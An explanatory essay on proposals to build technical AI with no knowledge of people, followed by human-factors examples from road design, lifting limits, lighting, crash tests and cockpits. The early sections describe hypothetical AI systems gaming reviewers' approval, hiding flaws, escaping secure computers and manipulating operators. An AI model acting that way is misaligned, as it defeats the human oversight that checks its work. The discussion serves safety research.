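# Knowledge of People in Engineering, Medicine and Science, and What an AI Without It Would Get Wrong

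## The proposal to build technical AI that knows nothing about people

A human-blind model is an AI model trained to know little or nothing about people. Some researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing harm, have proposed building very capable models of this kind. Developers would teach such a model mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering, but nothing that would let it predict how people think, choose or behave. Researchers call the part of a system that makes these predictions a human model, whatever form it takes. A system without one might still design a turbine or find a new alloy, but it would be poorly equipped to deceive the engineers who check its work.

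Most AI companies instead train one general model on a large part of everything people have written, and then try to make it behave well. Such a model can write a program, explain a tax form and console a widow, and it has also learned a good deal about people. Supporters of the human-blind model would give most of that up. They bet that much of what a very capable AI could do for the world is technical work, such as developing new medicines, materials and machines, and that an AI can do this work without a model of people.

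The obvious worry is that technology is made for people, who have to notice the warning light, take the pill and pay for the heat pump. Engineers and doctors know a lot about what people do in these situations, and it is not clear how much of that knowledge an AI could do without.

### How developers choose what a model learns

Developers build a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, in stages. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, they run an enormous amount of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers until it is good at predicting how each passage continues. The model learns what a lie is and how a sales pitch works without anyone explaining them, because the text is full of both and good predictions depend on knowing about them. Later, using much less material, the developers train the model to follow instructions and refuse certain requests.

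Pretraining filtering means removing chosen material from the text a model is first trained on, so that the model never learns from it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. They had another language model extract characteristic terms from 24,453 documents on related subjects, then searched every document in the training text for those terms. Nearly 92% of the documents contained too few of the terms to be flagged and were kept without further checks. The design sends the rest to a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples, which judges whether a document deals with the dangerous subject or only shares its vocabulary, as an ordinary biology textbook might. In their strictest version, the researchers left out the classifier and discarded every flagged document. Filtering took less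 than 1% of the computation used for training.

Acting this early is appealing because later safeguards are easy to remove. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone with a copy of a model can undo most of them with a few hundred steps of extra training, because the model still has the knowledge. A model that never read the material has to learn it from scratch. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* offers an alternative to filtering at this stage. It keeps the objectionable text and scores each passage for how well it fits human preferences, so that the model learns to tell objectionable text from the rest. This may produce a politer model, but the scoring requires a model of human preferences and the trained model keeps the knowledge, so the method is no use to anyone who wants a human-blind model.

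Knowledge of people is harder to filter out of training data than knowledge of pathogens. Most documents never mention a pathogen, but almost every document on the web comes from a person who wanted some effect on another person, and no list of words would pick out the ones that teach a model about people. A developer aiming for human-blindness would probably choose which documents to include rather than which to remove. This would produce a domain-restricted model, one trained only on chosen subjects such as mathematics, physics or engineering.

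### Why ignorance might be safer

The case against human models owes much to *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), a short essay by Ramana Kumar, then at the AI company DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The essay is about artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do, and it begins with the problem of checking what such a system produces.

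Suppose a team asks the system to design a mass transit network, to use the proposal's example, and has experts review the design before anyone builds it. A system that knows about transit but nothing about reviewers can get its design approved only by making it look right to people who understand transit, and the most likely way to do that is to produce a design that is right. A system that also knows about reviewers can instead search for a design they will approve, whether or not it is good. If a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good one, the search will tend to find the bad one.

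Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose one design in ten is good and reviewers approve every good one. If they also approve 5% of a human-blind system's bad designs, the share of approved designs that are good is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05), or about 69%. If giving the system a human model raises that 5% to 50%, the share falls to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50), or about 18%. The reviewers are as competent as before, but their approval is much weaker evidence that a design is good. Kumar and Garrabrant call this a loss of independent audit, and compare it to a student who prepares from past papers instead of learning the subject, so that a higher mark reveals less about what the student knows.

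The proposal's supporters concede that a system that knows nothing about people could still produce designs that mislead reviewers. When reviewers reject an odd design, engineers will adjust the system and run it again, and after enough rounds the surviving version may be the one whose flaws the reviewers cannot see. The supporters think this pressure is much weaker because it acts only once per review, while a system with a human model can optimise for approval continuously. That seems right for a team that examines a handful of designs by hand, but a company that automated both the reviewing and the adjusting would lose a good part of the benefit.

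Kumar and Garrabrant's next reason is that the first very capable systems will have bugs, because their designers will have misunderstood something or built it badly. It therefore matters how dangerous a system would be if it differed slightly from the intended one. If a coding error reversed the sign of the goal, a system meant to solve abstract puzzles would fail at them, but a system meant to satisfy human preferences, and equipped with an accurate account of them, would pursue whatever people like least. A system that holds people's values can also attract extortion, because an outsider may gain something from it by threatening what it protects.

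Manipulation belongs in the same category. A system that has gone wrong might need to hide the fact, break out of a secure computer or win over its operators. A good psychological model would make all of this easier, because the system could use it to predict what mistakes the operators will make and which loopholes they will overlook. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," they write. *HumanLLM* (2026), a project to make language models imitate human psychology more faithfully, illustrates how close they are. To improve role-playing and social science simulations, its researchers modelled authority bias, reciprocity, conformity and obedience, then advised against using the resulting models in automated negotiation or political messaging.

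Developers try to keep a model's knowledge of people and train it not to misuse that knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most such attempts bring mixed success or need cumbersome evaluations. Rewarding a model for truthful answers, for instance, can also reward deception too subtle for the evaluators to catch. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tested an AI model with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how often it succeeded in influencing them, and results differed between topics and between countries. Counting suspicious phrases would therefore be a poor way to monitor for harm. These difficulties explain why removing the knowledge at the source looks attractive, though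 they don't show that it would work better.

Two further reasons for the proposal assume that modelling people closely means simulating something like them. First, a detailed enough simulation might have experiences, and developers could mistreat it without knowing, which philosophers call mind crime. Second, a system that tries to predict beings who pursue goals might develop a part that pursues goals of its own. Kumar and Garrabrant think the added risk from such unexpected agents is small.

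These arguments concern systems that did not exist in 2019, and their two proponents say they do not mean them to be decisive. They admit that a system with no understanding of people is hard to use, mainly because it is hard to tell it what one wants. They advise developers to decide early whether human modelling is a good idea, and then either do it very well or not do it at all. They suggest that one way to avoid it is to train systems in artificial virtual worlds instead of on text and video made by people.

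### STEM AI and its weaknesses

A year later Evan Hubinger, a colleague of Garrabrant's at the institute, turned the idea into a proposal called "STEM AI", after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a model trained only on abstract problems from these fields. Its developers would use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting the computation inside a model, to make sure that it considers nothing outside those fields. Hubinger refers readers to Kumar and Garrabrant for the reasons behind the proposal.

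Hubinger evaluates all eleven proposals with the same four questions. Would we be happy with a system that pursued its training objective? Does training produce such a system? Can a team train it without losing its lead over rivals? Can the finished system do what people want advanced AI for?

STEM AI's objective is unsafe in theory, because Hubinger expects that unlimited training to solve technical problems as well as possible would produce a dangerous model. Some intermediate aims help with almost any goal, and they would set the model against people. The proposal depends on training never reaching that point. Restricting the model to technical subjects should help, but Hubinger does not think it is enough. A model that thinks only about abstract problems could still create another model to solve one, and the new model might not be restricted in the same way. He sees two remedies. Developers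 could prevent any search for ways to reach a goal from arising inside the model, or they could make sure that any such search is "myopic", meaning that it judges an answer against a fixed standard and not by its consequences. He hopes that leaving out a human model makes either remedy easier, since modelling an agent tends to make a system more like one, but nobody had demonstrated this when he wrote.

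Hubinger takes no position on how much STEM AI would cost to build. Machine learning had made progress on theorem proving and protein folding, but it remained to be seen how far that would scale. He sees the system's usefulness as the biggest open question, because confining it to technical problems could massively narrow what it is good for. But he thinks solving some purely technical problems, such as protein folding and nanotechnology, could bring greater economic gains than any other form of advanced AI, and could help cure major illnesses. If those are the reasons for wanting advanced AI, STEM AI might be enough.

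Many researchers hope to use the first very capable AI systems to help with alignment, the work of making later systems do what people intend. Hubinger's most serious objection to STEM AI is that it is the only one of the eleven proposals that cannot do this, because its safety comes from not thinking about people, including how to align an AI with them. It would speed up technology without improving anyone's understanding of alignment, and the new technology might make advanced AI easier for everyone to build but no more likely to be safe. Developers could use the system for technical projects that might help indirectly, such as emulating a whole brain in a computer, but he calls it quite unclear whether that would work.

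This claim is probably a little too strong. Kumar and Garrabrant list several kinds of safety research that do not rely on a human model, including systems that operators can safely interrupt, measures of unwanted side effects, formal specifications and secure containment. A system that knows nothing about people but is good at mathematics could presumably contribute to those. But it could not find out what people want or judge whether another system has understood them, and alignment requires both.

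### A ban on the science of human weakness

Martin Skladany, a law professor at Penn State Dickinson Law, proposes a narrower exclusion, imposed by lawmakers, in *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, an essay for the magazine Noema. He observes that regulators look mainly at what AI systems put out, and argues that they should also forbid certain inputs, a restriction he calls "datarails" by analogy with guardrails. His list covers behavioural economics, the study of how people depart from rational choice, including framing, anchoring, loss aversion, present bias and herd behaviour. It also covers neuroscience, including how regions of the brain interact and how time pressure, rewards and punishments affect decisions.

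To enforce the ban, Skladany would require AI companies to document how they kept the material out and to hand over a random sample of their training data. Governments could try to trick models into revealing forbidden knowledge, and pay outside hackers who succeed. He would allow exceptions for limited systems that serve medical and public health research in specific contexts, and possibly for specialised educational tools, which he would keep isolated from other AI programs and from the internet.

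A model trained under this rule would not be human-blind. It would lose the textbooks on loss aversion but keep the advertisements, courtroom speeches, novels and arguments on internet forums. People learned to exploit loss aversion from examples like these long before anyone named it. Skladany accepts that an AI might learn the same things from how people communicate, but answers that this is no reason to hand them over now. That is fair, but the effect of the ban then depends on how much the research teaches a model beyond what it learns from the examples, which he does not estimate.

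Skladany makes an exception for medicine and public health, so he evidently thinks that they sometimes need the knowledge he wants to ban. Both are sciences, and a planner sorting subjects into technical and human ones might well have called them technical. Other technical subjects may need this knowledge too. For example, his list includes how time pressure changes decisions, which the designer of a control room would want to know.

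### Where separation already works

Some very capable systems have needed no model of people. In 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Its developers gave it the rules but no records of human games. It began with random moves and played against itself, and the result of each game served as the training signal, so that moves that led to wins became more likely. It went on to win 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. No one had to judge a move during training, because the rules determine who has won.

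Protein structure prediction is closer to useful science. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids, and laboratories can check the prediction against structures they have measured. Whether the prediction is correct does not depend on who reads it or on what a patient, nurse or buyer does afterwards.

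These two successes show that a system can be superhuman at a demanding task while knowing nothing about people, but it is less certain that they support the case for STEM AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also cites AlphaFold as a system that is easy to control, because it combines high ability in one narrow domain with no autonomy and no generality. On that account, AlphaFold is safe because it is narrow, and its ignorance of people is a by-product. A STEM AI that covered all of engineering would be quite general, so AlphaFold's record would be weaker evidence of its safety.

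The closest existing thing to a broad domain-restricted model may come from Polymathic AI, a project that trains large models on scientific data and released one called Walrus in 2025. Miles Cranmer, a physicist on the project, described the approach in Quanta Magazine's *The Physicist Working to Build Science-Literate AI* (2025) as giving a model all the science data one can get. In the Simons Foundation's *Building an AI That Understands the Universe* (2026), the project's lead, Shirley Ho, compares it to learning languages, where someone who knows seven finds the eighth easy. The researchers object that nothing grounds models trained on web text in physical reality. Safety is not among their reasons, which is mildly encouraging for the proposal because it means people have other reasons to build such models.

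*Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a preprint on language models specialised in a single domain, claims that such bounded systems may be a safer path to many of the benefits people expect from general AI. Part of its evidence is that one such model, Mini-Enedina, reportedly did not respond with the confident, plausible errors of general models when asked questions from outside its domain. This tests whether the model stays within its competence, not what it had learned about people.

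The Canadian nonprofit LawZero, in a project led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes an AI that lacks goals of its own rather than knowledge of people. This "Scientist AI" would only make honest predictions about the world. LawZero published a mathematical safety case for it in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). If the idea worked, a system could know exactly how to manipulate someone but have no reason to, so it would be unnecessary to give up the knowledge of people that STEM AI leaves out.

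### Four kinds of knowledge about people

Technical work draws on at least four kinds of knowledge about people, and some are much more closely related to manipulation than others. Proposals to build technical AI without this knowledge tend to treat it as a single thing that a system either has or lacks.

Knowledge of *bodies and senses* is the least related to manipulation, and a manipulator could do very little with it. It covers what people can reach, lift, see, hear and endure, such as how hot a handle can get before it burns the hand or how loud an alarm must be beside a running engine. Knowledge of *attention and error* covers what people notice, how quickly they react, how long they can watch a dull screen and which of two similar switches they will press by mistake. It is more sensitive than it looks, because a system trying to get a flaw past a tired reviewer would need it.

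Knowledge of *behaviour in use and in markets* covers whether people get a thing and what they do with it. Patients stop taking antibiotics when they feel better, machinists remove the guard from a saw that slows them down, and householders decline to pay extra for an efficient boiler. Advertisers rely on this knowledge, and much of Skladany's list belongs in this category. Knowledge of *persuasion and strategy* is the closest to manipulation. It covers how to change what a person believes or does, and how that person will act on realising that someone is trying. Negotiators and swindlers need it, but an engineer calculating the load on a beam has no obvious use for it.

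The form of the knowledge matters as much as the kind. A human constant is a measured fact about people that can be written as a number. For example, a road designer can look up the time a driver takes to start braking and put it into a formula without knowing anything else about drivers. A behavioural response is what people do because of a design, a rule or a treatment, and it changes when the design changes. If the designer straightens and widens the road so that drivers can see further, some will drive faster, and the road will be less safe than the designer calculated. Nobody can look up this response for a road that does not exist yet, so someone has to predict it or build the road and observe what drivers do.

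An engineer could give a human-blind model the braking time, just as they could give it the density of steel. But the model would need a new prediction of the drivers' response for every road it considered, and that prediction would have to come from a person or system with a model of people. How well a technical AI that knows nothing about people could work therefore depends on which of the four kinds of knowledge each technical task needs, and on whether a person can supply that knowledge as a number or the system must be able to predict people itself.

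## Human measurements inside engineering formulas and standards

Road engineers have to make sure that drivers can see far enough ahead to stop. They call the length of road this takes the stopping sight distance, and they use it to decide how sharply a road can bend past a wall and how abruptly it can pass over a hill. The usual US formula comes from AASHTO's *A Policy on Geometric Design of Highways and Streets* (2019), the manual of the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials. In metric units it is

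distance = 0.278Vt + 0.039V²/a

where V is the speed in kilometres per hour, t is the driver's reaction time in seconds, and a is the rate at which the car slows, in metres per second squared. The physics is elementary. Until the driver brakes, the car covers its speed multiplied by the time, and 0.278 converts kilometres per hour into metres per second. After that, a car slowing at a steady rate needs its speed squared, divided by twice that rate, to come to rest. The 0.039 combines that division by two with the change of units.

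### The driver in the road formula

AASHTO sets the driver's reaction time, t, at 2.5 s and the braking deceleration, a, at 3.4 m/s². At 100 km/h the car travels 0.278 × 100 × 2.5 = 69.5 m before it begins to slow and another 0.039 × 100² / 3.4 = 114.7 m while braking. The total is about 184 m, which AASHTO rounds up to 185 m.

An engineer who forgot the driver's reaction time would set t to zero and get 115 m. If the engineer then built a bend where drivers could see exactly that far, a driver who took 2.5 s to react to a stalled car coming into view would have only 45 m left for braking and would hit the car at about 78 km/h.

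The 3.4 m/s² is a measure of how hard people brake, not a property of tyres and asphalt. In the experiments described in *Driver Braking Performance in Stopping Sight Distance Situations*, drivers reached peak decelerations of 6.9 to 9.1 m/s² but braked less hard over a whole stop. On wet roads, 90% of drivers without anti-lock brakes chose an average rate of at least 3.4 m/s², so nearly all drivers match or exceed the design value. If a were 6.9 m/s² and t were zero, the formula would give 57 m. A driver with a 2.5 s reaction time would travel that far and reach the obstacle at full speed before touching the brake.

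These differences affect how much earth the builders move. On a hilltop where a 2% climb turns into a 2% descent, AASHTO's method requires a curve about 208 m long for drivers to see 185 m ahead, but only about 66 m long for them to see 115 m ahead. The calculation also uses the height of the driver's eye, which it sets at 1.08 m above the road. Savolainen, Gates and colleagues (2023), in *Acceleration, Deceleration and Stopping Sight Distance Criteria for Geometric Design of Highways*, measured vehicles in three states and found that 95% of drivers' eyes are now higher than 1.11 m. They propose raising the design value to 1.14 m.

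### Where 2.5 seconds came from

*A New Stopping Sight Distance Model for Use in Highway Geometric Design* (Fambro, Fitzpatrick and Koppa, 1998) reports that engineers formalised the stopping distance model in 1940 and have since revised its values for the driver. The case for a driver reaction time of 2.5 s relies on a Swedish field study that Johansson and Rumar published in 1971. As *Characteristics of Emerging Road and Trail Users and Their Safety* summarises it, they timed 321 drivers who knew they would have to brake. The average was 0.66 s, but about one driver in ten took 1.5 s or longer. Drivers who did not expect to brake needed roughly a second more, so a slow driver taken by surprise needs about 2.5 s.

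In its 1994 edition, reproduced by the University of Idaho, AASHTO reasoned that the reaction time should be long enough for nearly all drivers under most conditions, and that 2.5 s was adequate for about 90% of the drivers studied. Researchers can measure how slow the slowest tenth of drivers are, but whether to build roads for them is a choice for highway departments, and other countries have chosen differently. According to Trafitec's *Nordic Human Factors Guidelines Reaktionstid* (2023), Germany uses 2.0 s at all speeds, while Finland uses 2.0 s outside towns and allows 1.5 s in urban traffic at up to 80 km/h. Using the German value in the American formula would shorten the distance by about 14 m at 100 km/h.

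Later experiments gave shorter times. In *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations*, drivers who met an unexpected object took about 1.1 s on average to respond, and 95% responded within 2.0 s. However, those drivers knew they were in a study. *Speed and Sight Criteria for Geometric Design* (Savolainen, Donnell and Rosenow, 2025) compared earlier test-track studies with studies of everyday driving. On test tracks, average reaction times to something unexpected ranged from about 1.0 to 1.5 s, and drivers differed little from one another. In everyday driving, the averages were higher, up to 2.1 s for distracted drivers, and the spread was several times as wide.

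Their own figures come from a project that put recording instruments in the cars of more than 3,400 drivers and logged over five million trips. In the recorded crashes and near-crashes, the average reaction time was 1.3 s, and 90% of drivers reacted within 2.2 s. They recommend replacing the 2.5 s reaction time with 2.2 s and using a deceleration of about 3.6 m/s² on fast and rural roads, which would reduce the design distance at 100 km/h from 185 m to 170 m. They also estimate that at 60 miles per hour only about 3% of drivers in such emergencies need more distance than the present standard provides. The share is well below 10% because few drivers both react slowly and brake gently.

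A driver's reaction time may not be a constant. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (2016) analysed real rear-end emergencies and found that braking depended strongly on how fast the vehicle ahead was growing in the driver's view. Drivers typically began to brake less than a second after the situation reached a certain urgency, and sooner when it was more urgent. On this account, the 2.5 s figure summarises many situations, and it works as long as the road being designed resembles the ones where researchers took the measurements.

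AASHTO uses a longer "decision sight distance" where drivers have to make sense of a cluttered scene, such as a toll plaza or a junction surrounded by advertising signs. It allows 3.0 s before braking for a stop on a rural road and 9.1 s for a stop on an urban road. At 100 km/h, the urban time requires 370 m of visibility, twice the ordinary distance. An engineer can look up these times, but has to judge whether drivers will find a particular junction confusing to know which one to use.

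Drivers also adapt to the road. On freeways, Savolainen's team found 0.43 crashes per million vehicle miles where visibility was shortest and 0.25 where it was longest. On other roads, the stretches with the shortest visibility had about the same crash rate as those with the longest, though they had only eight crashes in total. This may be because people slow down when they cannot see far.

### How much a person may lift

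The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US government agency, publishes an equation for the weight a worker can safely lift with two hands. It starts from 23 kg, the limit for an ideal lift, and multiplies that by six factors, each at most 1, to get the recommended weight limit.

For example, a packer might move 12 kg cartons from a low pallet to a bench. At the start of each lift, the packer is twisted 45° to reach the carton, with hands 40 cm in front of the ankles and 30 cm above the floor. The carton rises 70 cm. The packer does this once a minute for a full working day, and the cartons are reasonably easy to hold but have no proper handles.

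| Factor | What it describes | How to find it | This lift | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | Reach from ankles to hands, H | 25 / H | 40 cm | 0.625 |
| Vertical | Height of the hands, V | 1 − 0.003 × (gap between V and 75) | 30 cm | 0.865 |
| Distance | How far the load rises, D | 0.82 + 4.5 / D | 70 cm | 0.884 |
| Asymmetry | Twist of the body, A | 1 − 0.0032 × A | 45° | 0.856 |
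| Frequency | Lifts per minute and hours worked | Printed table | 1 a minute, all day | 0.75 |
| Coupling | Quality of the grip | Printed table | Fair | 0.95 |

Multiplying 23 kg by all six multipliers gives a limit of 6.7 kg. Dividing the carton's actual weight by this limit gives the lifting index, here 1.8. An index above 1 means the job puts some workers at increased risk of back injury. The packer's employer could lower the index by raising the pallet or moving it so that nobody has to twist. A full analysis also calculates the limit at the bench, where the packer sets the carton down, and uses the lower of the two limits.

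Nearly every number in the table comes from the human body. A load can hardly come closer than 25 cm without hitting the person carrying it, and 75 cm is about the height of a standing worker's knuckles. Raising 12 kg by 70 cm takes about 82 joules wherever the carton is and however the packer stands, so a calculation of energy alone would give the same result for an easy lift and a harmful one. Reach matters because a load held farther away pulls harder on the lower back, like a weight at the end of a longer lever, so an engineer has to know about the back to judge the lift.

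The 23 kg limit also depends partly on what people are willing to lift. The committee that NIOSH convened in 1985 reviewed evidence on the forces in the body, the energy the work demands, and injuries among workers, as well as psychophysical studies, in which volunteers adjust a load until they think they could keep lifting it for a whole shift. According to *Evaluation of Lifting Tasks*, the resulting limit suits about 90% of adults, including 99% of men but only 75% of women. A warehouse that applies the equation correctly can therefore still set loads that are too heavy for about one woman in four.

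Specialists in lifting wrote NIOSH's first lifting equation, from 1981, yet it covered only lifts made straight in front of the body and left out the quality of the grip. NIOSH added twisting and grip in 1991, but acknowledged that the new equation had not been fully validated. *Applications Manual for the Revised NIOSH Lifting Equation* (Waters, Putz-Anderson and Garg, 1994) explains how to use it, and the foreword to the 2021 edition reports that studies have since confirmed the lifting index as a measure of risk. The equation is also the basis of an international standard.

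### The average airman

Designers who include body measurements in their calculations can still choose the wrong ones, and the average is a tempting choice. In 1950 the US Air Force measured several thousand of its flying personnel, partly because it suspected they no longer fitted cockpits designed around average measurements from an earlier generation. Gilbert Daniels, a young researcher who had worked on the survey, used the data to find out how many of the men were average and published the answer in a short technical note, *The "Average Man"?* (1952).

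Daniels compared ten body measurements of 4,063 men, and counted a man as roughly average on a measurement if he fell within a narrow band around the mean. By this definition, 1,055 men, or about 26%, were average in height. Of these, 302 were also average in chest circumference, and 143 of those were average in sleeve length too. The next six measurements reduced the number to 73, 28, 12, 6, 3 and 2, and no man was average on all ten.

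Part of this result is arithmetic, since each added measurement excludes more men. If each band held 26% of the men and the measurements were independent, about 70 men would have been average on the first three. Daniels found 143, so tall men do tend to have long arms and large chests, but the correlation is too weak for any man to have been average on all ten. With a wider band, some men would have been. The ten measurements, which included the neck and the thigh, also seem better suited to tailoring than to cockpit design. Even so, a cockpit has many dimensions, and a pilot with average legs and short arms may be unable to reach a switch.

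*The End of Average* (2016), by the psychologist Todd Rose, reports that the Air Force then began to require cockpits that fitted everyone from the 5th to the 95th percentile on each important dimension. Manufacturers objected to the cost, then produced adjustable seats, pedals and helmet straps. Specifying a range instead of a single number changed the design, because a seat that fits a range of people has to be adjustable.

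### Light measured by the eye

The candela, the unit for the intensity of light in a given direction, depends on the human eye. Most of the basic units of science do not depend on people; the second, for instance, depends on the behaviour of caesium atoms. The lumen measures the total light a lamp gives out, and one candela is one lumen spread over a standard cone of directions. The candela's definition sets green light with a frequency of 540 × 10¹² hertz, or a wavelength of about 555 nanometres, at 683 lumens per watt.

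The eye is most sensitive to light near 555 nanometres, where one watt gives 683 lumens. For any other colour, engineers multiply 683 by a fraction from a curve that the International Commission on Illumination adopted in 1924, after experiments in which people compared the brightness of coloured lights. One watt of red light at 650 nanometres gives about 73 lumens, one watt of blue light at 450 nanometres gives about 26, and one watt of infrared gives none, although a power meter would show the same reading for all three.

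An engineer who judged lamps by the power they radiate would rate the old filament bulb highly, even though it sends out most of its energy as infrared, which people cannot see. Maximising lumens per watt would work better, but the lamp that scores best on that measure gives only a single shade of green light, under which nobody can tell a ripe tomato from an unripe one by colour. Many towns once lit their streets with low-pressure sodium lamps, which were very efficient, but their light was almost pure yellow, so people could see parked cars but not their colours. Lighting designers now use a separate measure, also based on human vision, for how well a lamp shows colours.

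The curve has limits that the rating on a lamp's box does not show. Vision scientists have known for decades that the curve is somewhat too low at the blue end. It also applies only to eyes adapted to daylight. In near darkness, a different set of receptors takes over, and these are most sensitive at about 507 nanometres. The lens also yellows in old age and lets less blue light through.

### The wrong body in the crash test

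Car makers crash-test their designs with instrumented dummies. The most widely used dummy in frontal tests, the Hybrid III, dates from the 1970s and represents a man about 175 cm tall, weighing about 78 kg. Its makers derived the female version largely by scaling down the male one, and it represents a very small woman, about 150 cm tall and weighing about 49 kg. In the frontal crash test for the US government's star ratings, the male dummy is in the driver's seat and the female dummy is in the front passenger seat.

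Women have often been hurt more seriously than men in real crashes. *Vulnerability of Female Drivers Involved in Motor Vehicle Crashes* (Bose, Segui-Gomez and Crandall, 2011) found that the odds of severe injury were 47% higher for belted women than for belted men in comparable crashes. *Automobile Injury Trends in the Contemporary Fleet* (Forman, Poplin and colleagues, 2019) found that in frontal collisions, belted women had 73% higher odds of serious injury, after adjusting for crash severity, age, height and build.

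It is less clear how much of this gap the dummy explains. Brumbelow and Jermakian, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, argue in *Injury Risks and Crashworthiness Benefits for Females and Males* (2022) that much of it reflects the cars women drive, which tend to be smaller and lighter, and the kinds of crash they are in. When they compared similar crashes, the gap shrank, though women still suffered more leg injuries. The gap in deaths has narrowed in newer cars. In *Female Crash Fatality Risk Relative to Males for Similar Physical Impacts* (2022), researchers at the US road safety regulator estimated that a woman's risk of dying in a similar impact was about 18% higher than a man's in cars up to model year 2009, and about 6% higher in later ones. Better belts and airbags evidently helped women even though engineers had tuned them mostly on a male dummy. The extra leg injuries are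 harder to attribute to differences in cars or crashes, and are the sort of harm one would expect if designers had relied on a dummy with male legs.

In November 2025 the US Department of Transportation unveiled a new female crash-test dummy, the THOR-05F, whose neck, collarbone, pelvis and legs are modelled on women's anatomy. The regulator had not yet finished the rules for using it in official tests. The "05" means that it too represents a woman at the 5th percentile for size, so those tests would still have no dummy of average female build. Swedish researchers led by Astrid Linder presented an average-sized female dummy in 2022, 162 cm tall and weighing 62 kg, for use in rear-end collision tests.

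### Knowing that a number is needed

All these measurements are published, so the engineering manuals used to train a domain-restricted model would include the 2.5 s, the 23 kg and the lumen. A developer who removed everything about people from the training data would also remove these measurements, and an engineer would then have to restore them by hand.

Putting the human measurements back is easy only for someone who knows they are missing. When the driver's reaction time t is zero, the stopping formula still gives the right answer for a car that brakes the instant an obstacle comes into view, so nothing in the physics shows that a person is missing. Road engineers have had since 1940 to work out which human facts their formula needs, and lifting specialists took ten years to add twisting to theirs. A human-blind model designing a new kind of vehicle or tool would have no such history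 to draw on, so the people instructing it would have to think of every relevant fact themselves. A later section discusses whether they can do that in a written specification.

They would also have to say whom each number describes. A human-blind model could apply the 23 kg limit correctly and have no reason to suspect that the limit leaves out a quarter of women. It could tune a seat belt to the Hybrid III for years without learning that the dummy represents a man. Experienced engineers also tuned belts to a male dummy, even though women rode in the cars they designed, so knowing about people does not always prevent this mistake. But those engineers could read the injury records and work out what had gone wrong.

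## How people respond to the equipment they are given

In 1947 Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, of the psychology branch at the US military's Aero Medical Laboratory in Ohio, published a study of 460 mistakes that pilots had made with aircraft controls. Investigators usually blamed such mistakes on "pilot error", and the usual remedy was to select better pilots or train them harder. According to *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (Walsh, 2022), Fitts and Jones instead started from the proposition that many accidents result directly from how designers build equipment and where they put it.

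An engineer could have used a table of arm lengths to make sure that every pilot could reach every lever, but not to predict which lever a pilot would pull by mistake, because that depends on the levers. Fitts and Jones helped found human factors, or ergonomics, the study of how people's bodies, senses, attention and habits matter for the design of equipment and work.

### Pilot error and the cockpit

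In about half of the 460 accounts, the pilot used the wrong control. Roughly one mistake in five involved the handles that controlled engine power. Pilots had to move these in a fixed order to gain power and in the reverse order to reduce it, yet few aircraft had them in that order. Pilots also often confused the lever for the wing flaps with the lever for the wheels.

*The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (Roscoe, 1997) describes how in 1943 the US Army asked Alphonse Chapanis, the only psychologist at Wright Field, why the crews of B-17 bombers and two other types of aircraft so often retracted the wheels after landing when they meant to raise the flaps. Chapanis noticed that the two controls were side by side and nearly identical. On the C-47, a transport aircraft, they were further apart and worked differently, and its crews did not make the mistake. Mechanics fixed a small rubber-tyred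 wheel to the end of the wheel control and a wedge to the flap control, so crews could tell them apart by touch. After the war, manufacturers around the world adopted the shaped controls.

Roscoe wrote largely from memory and gives no accident counts, so the claim that crews of the modified aircraft stopped retracting their wheels by mistake may be overstated. Pilots have also continued to confuse the wheel and flap controls. AINonline's *Explaining Unexplainable Pilot Action Slips* (2026) reports that the first officer of a Dash 8-400 airliner raised the flaps instead of the wheels after take-off in 2018, and that investigators noted other operators had had the same trouble.

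A designer who knew nothing about people would quite possibly have produced the B-17's panel. Two identical switches are cheaper to buy and replace than two different ones, and putting them together makes sense because crews used them one after the other. Nothing in the aerodynamics or the wiring counts against this design.

The altimeter of the time had to cover 40,000 feet in steps of 20 feet, or 2,000 divisions, on a dial less than three inches across. One pointer going round once could not show that many, so makers fitted three, which the pilot read together like the hands of a clock. This solved the technical problem well, because the reading was complete, unambiguous and accurate to 20 feet. *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (Fitts and Jones, 1947), a companion study of 270 mistakes in reading instruments, found that pilots misread the altimeter more often than any other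 instrument. In 36 of the accounts, the pilot was wrong by exactly 1,000 feet, and usually believed the aircraft was higher than it was. One B-29 pilot, practising landings at night, flew into the ground short of the runway and survived because the aircraft bounced in an open field.

Fitts and Jones concluded that better design could eliminate most of these errors, but they had assumed from the start that design caused many of them. They also relied on volunteers' memories, which leave out errors that nobody noticed and those that killed everyone who could have described them. Their best evidence is that fully trained first pilots made 125 of the 270 errors, so more training would probably not have been enough.

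A later report, *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design* (Fitts, 1949), uses a small calculation to show why engineers should care about operator error. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If a machine contributes an error of 10 units and its operator contributes 50, the total is √(10² + 50²), or about 51. Perfecting the machine reduces the total to 50, an improvement of 2%, whereas halving the operator's error reduces it to about 27. An AI designer without knowledge of people would work on the machine's error, since it would have no way to reduce the operator's.

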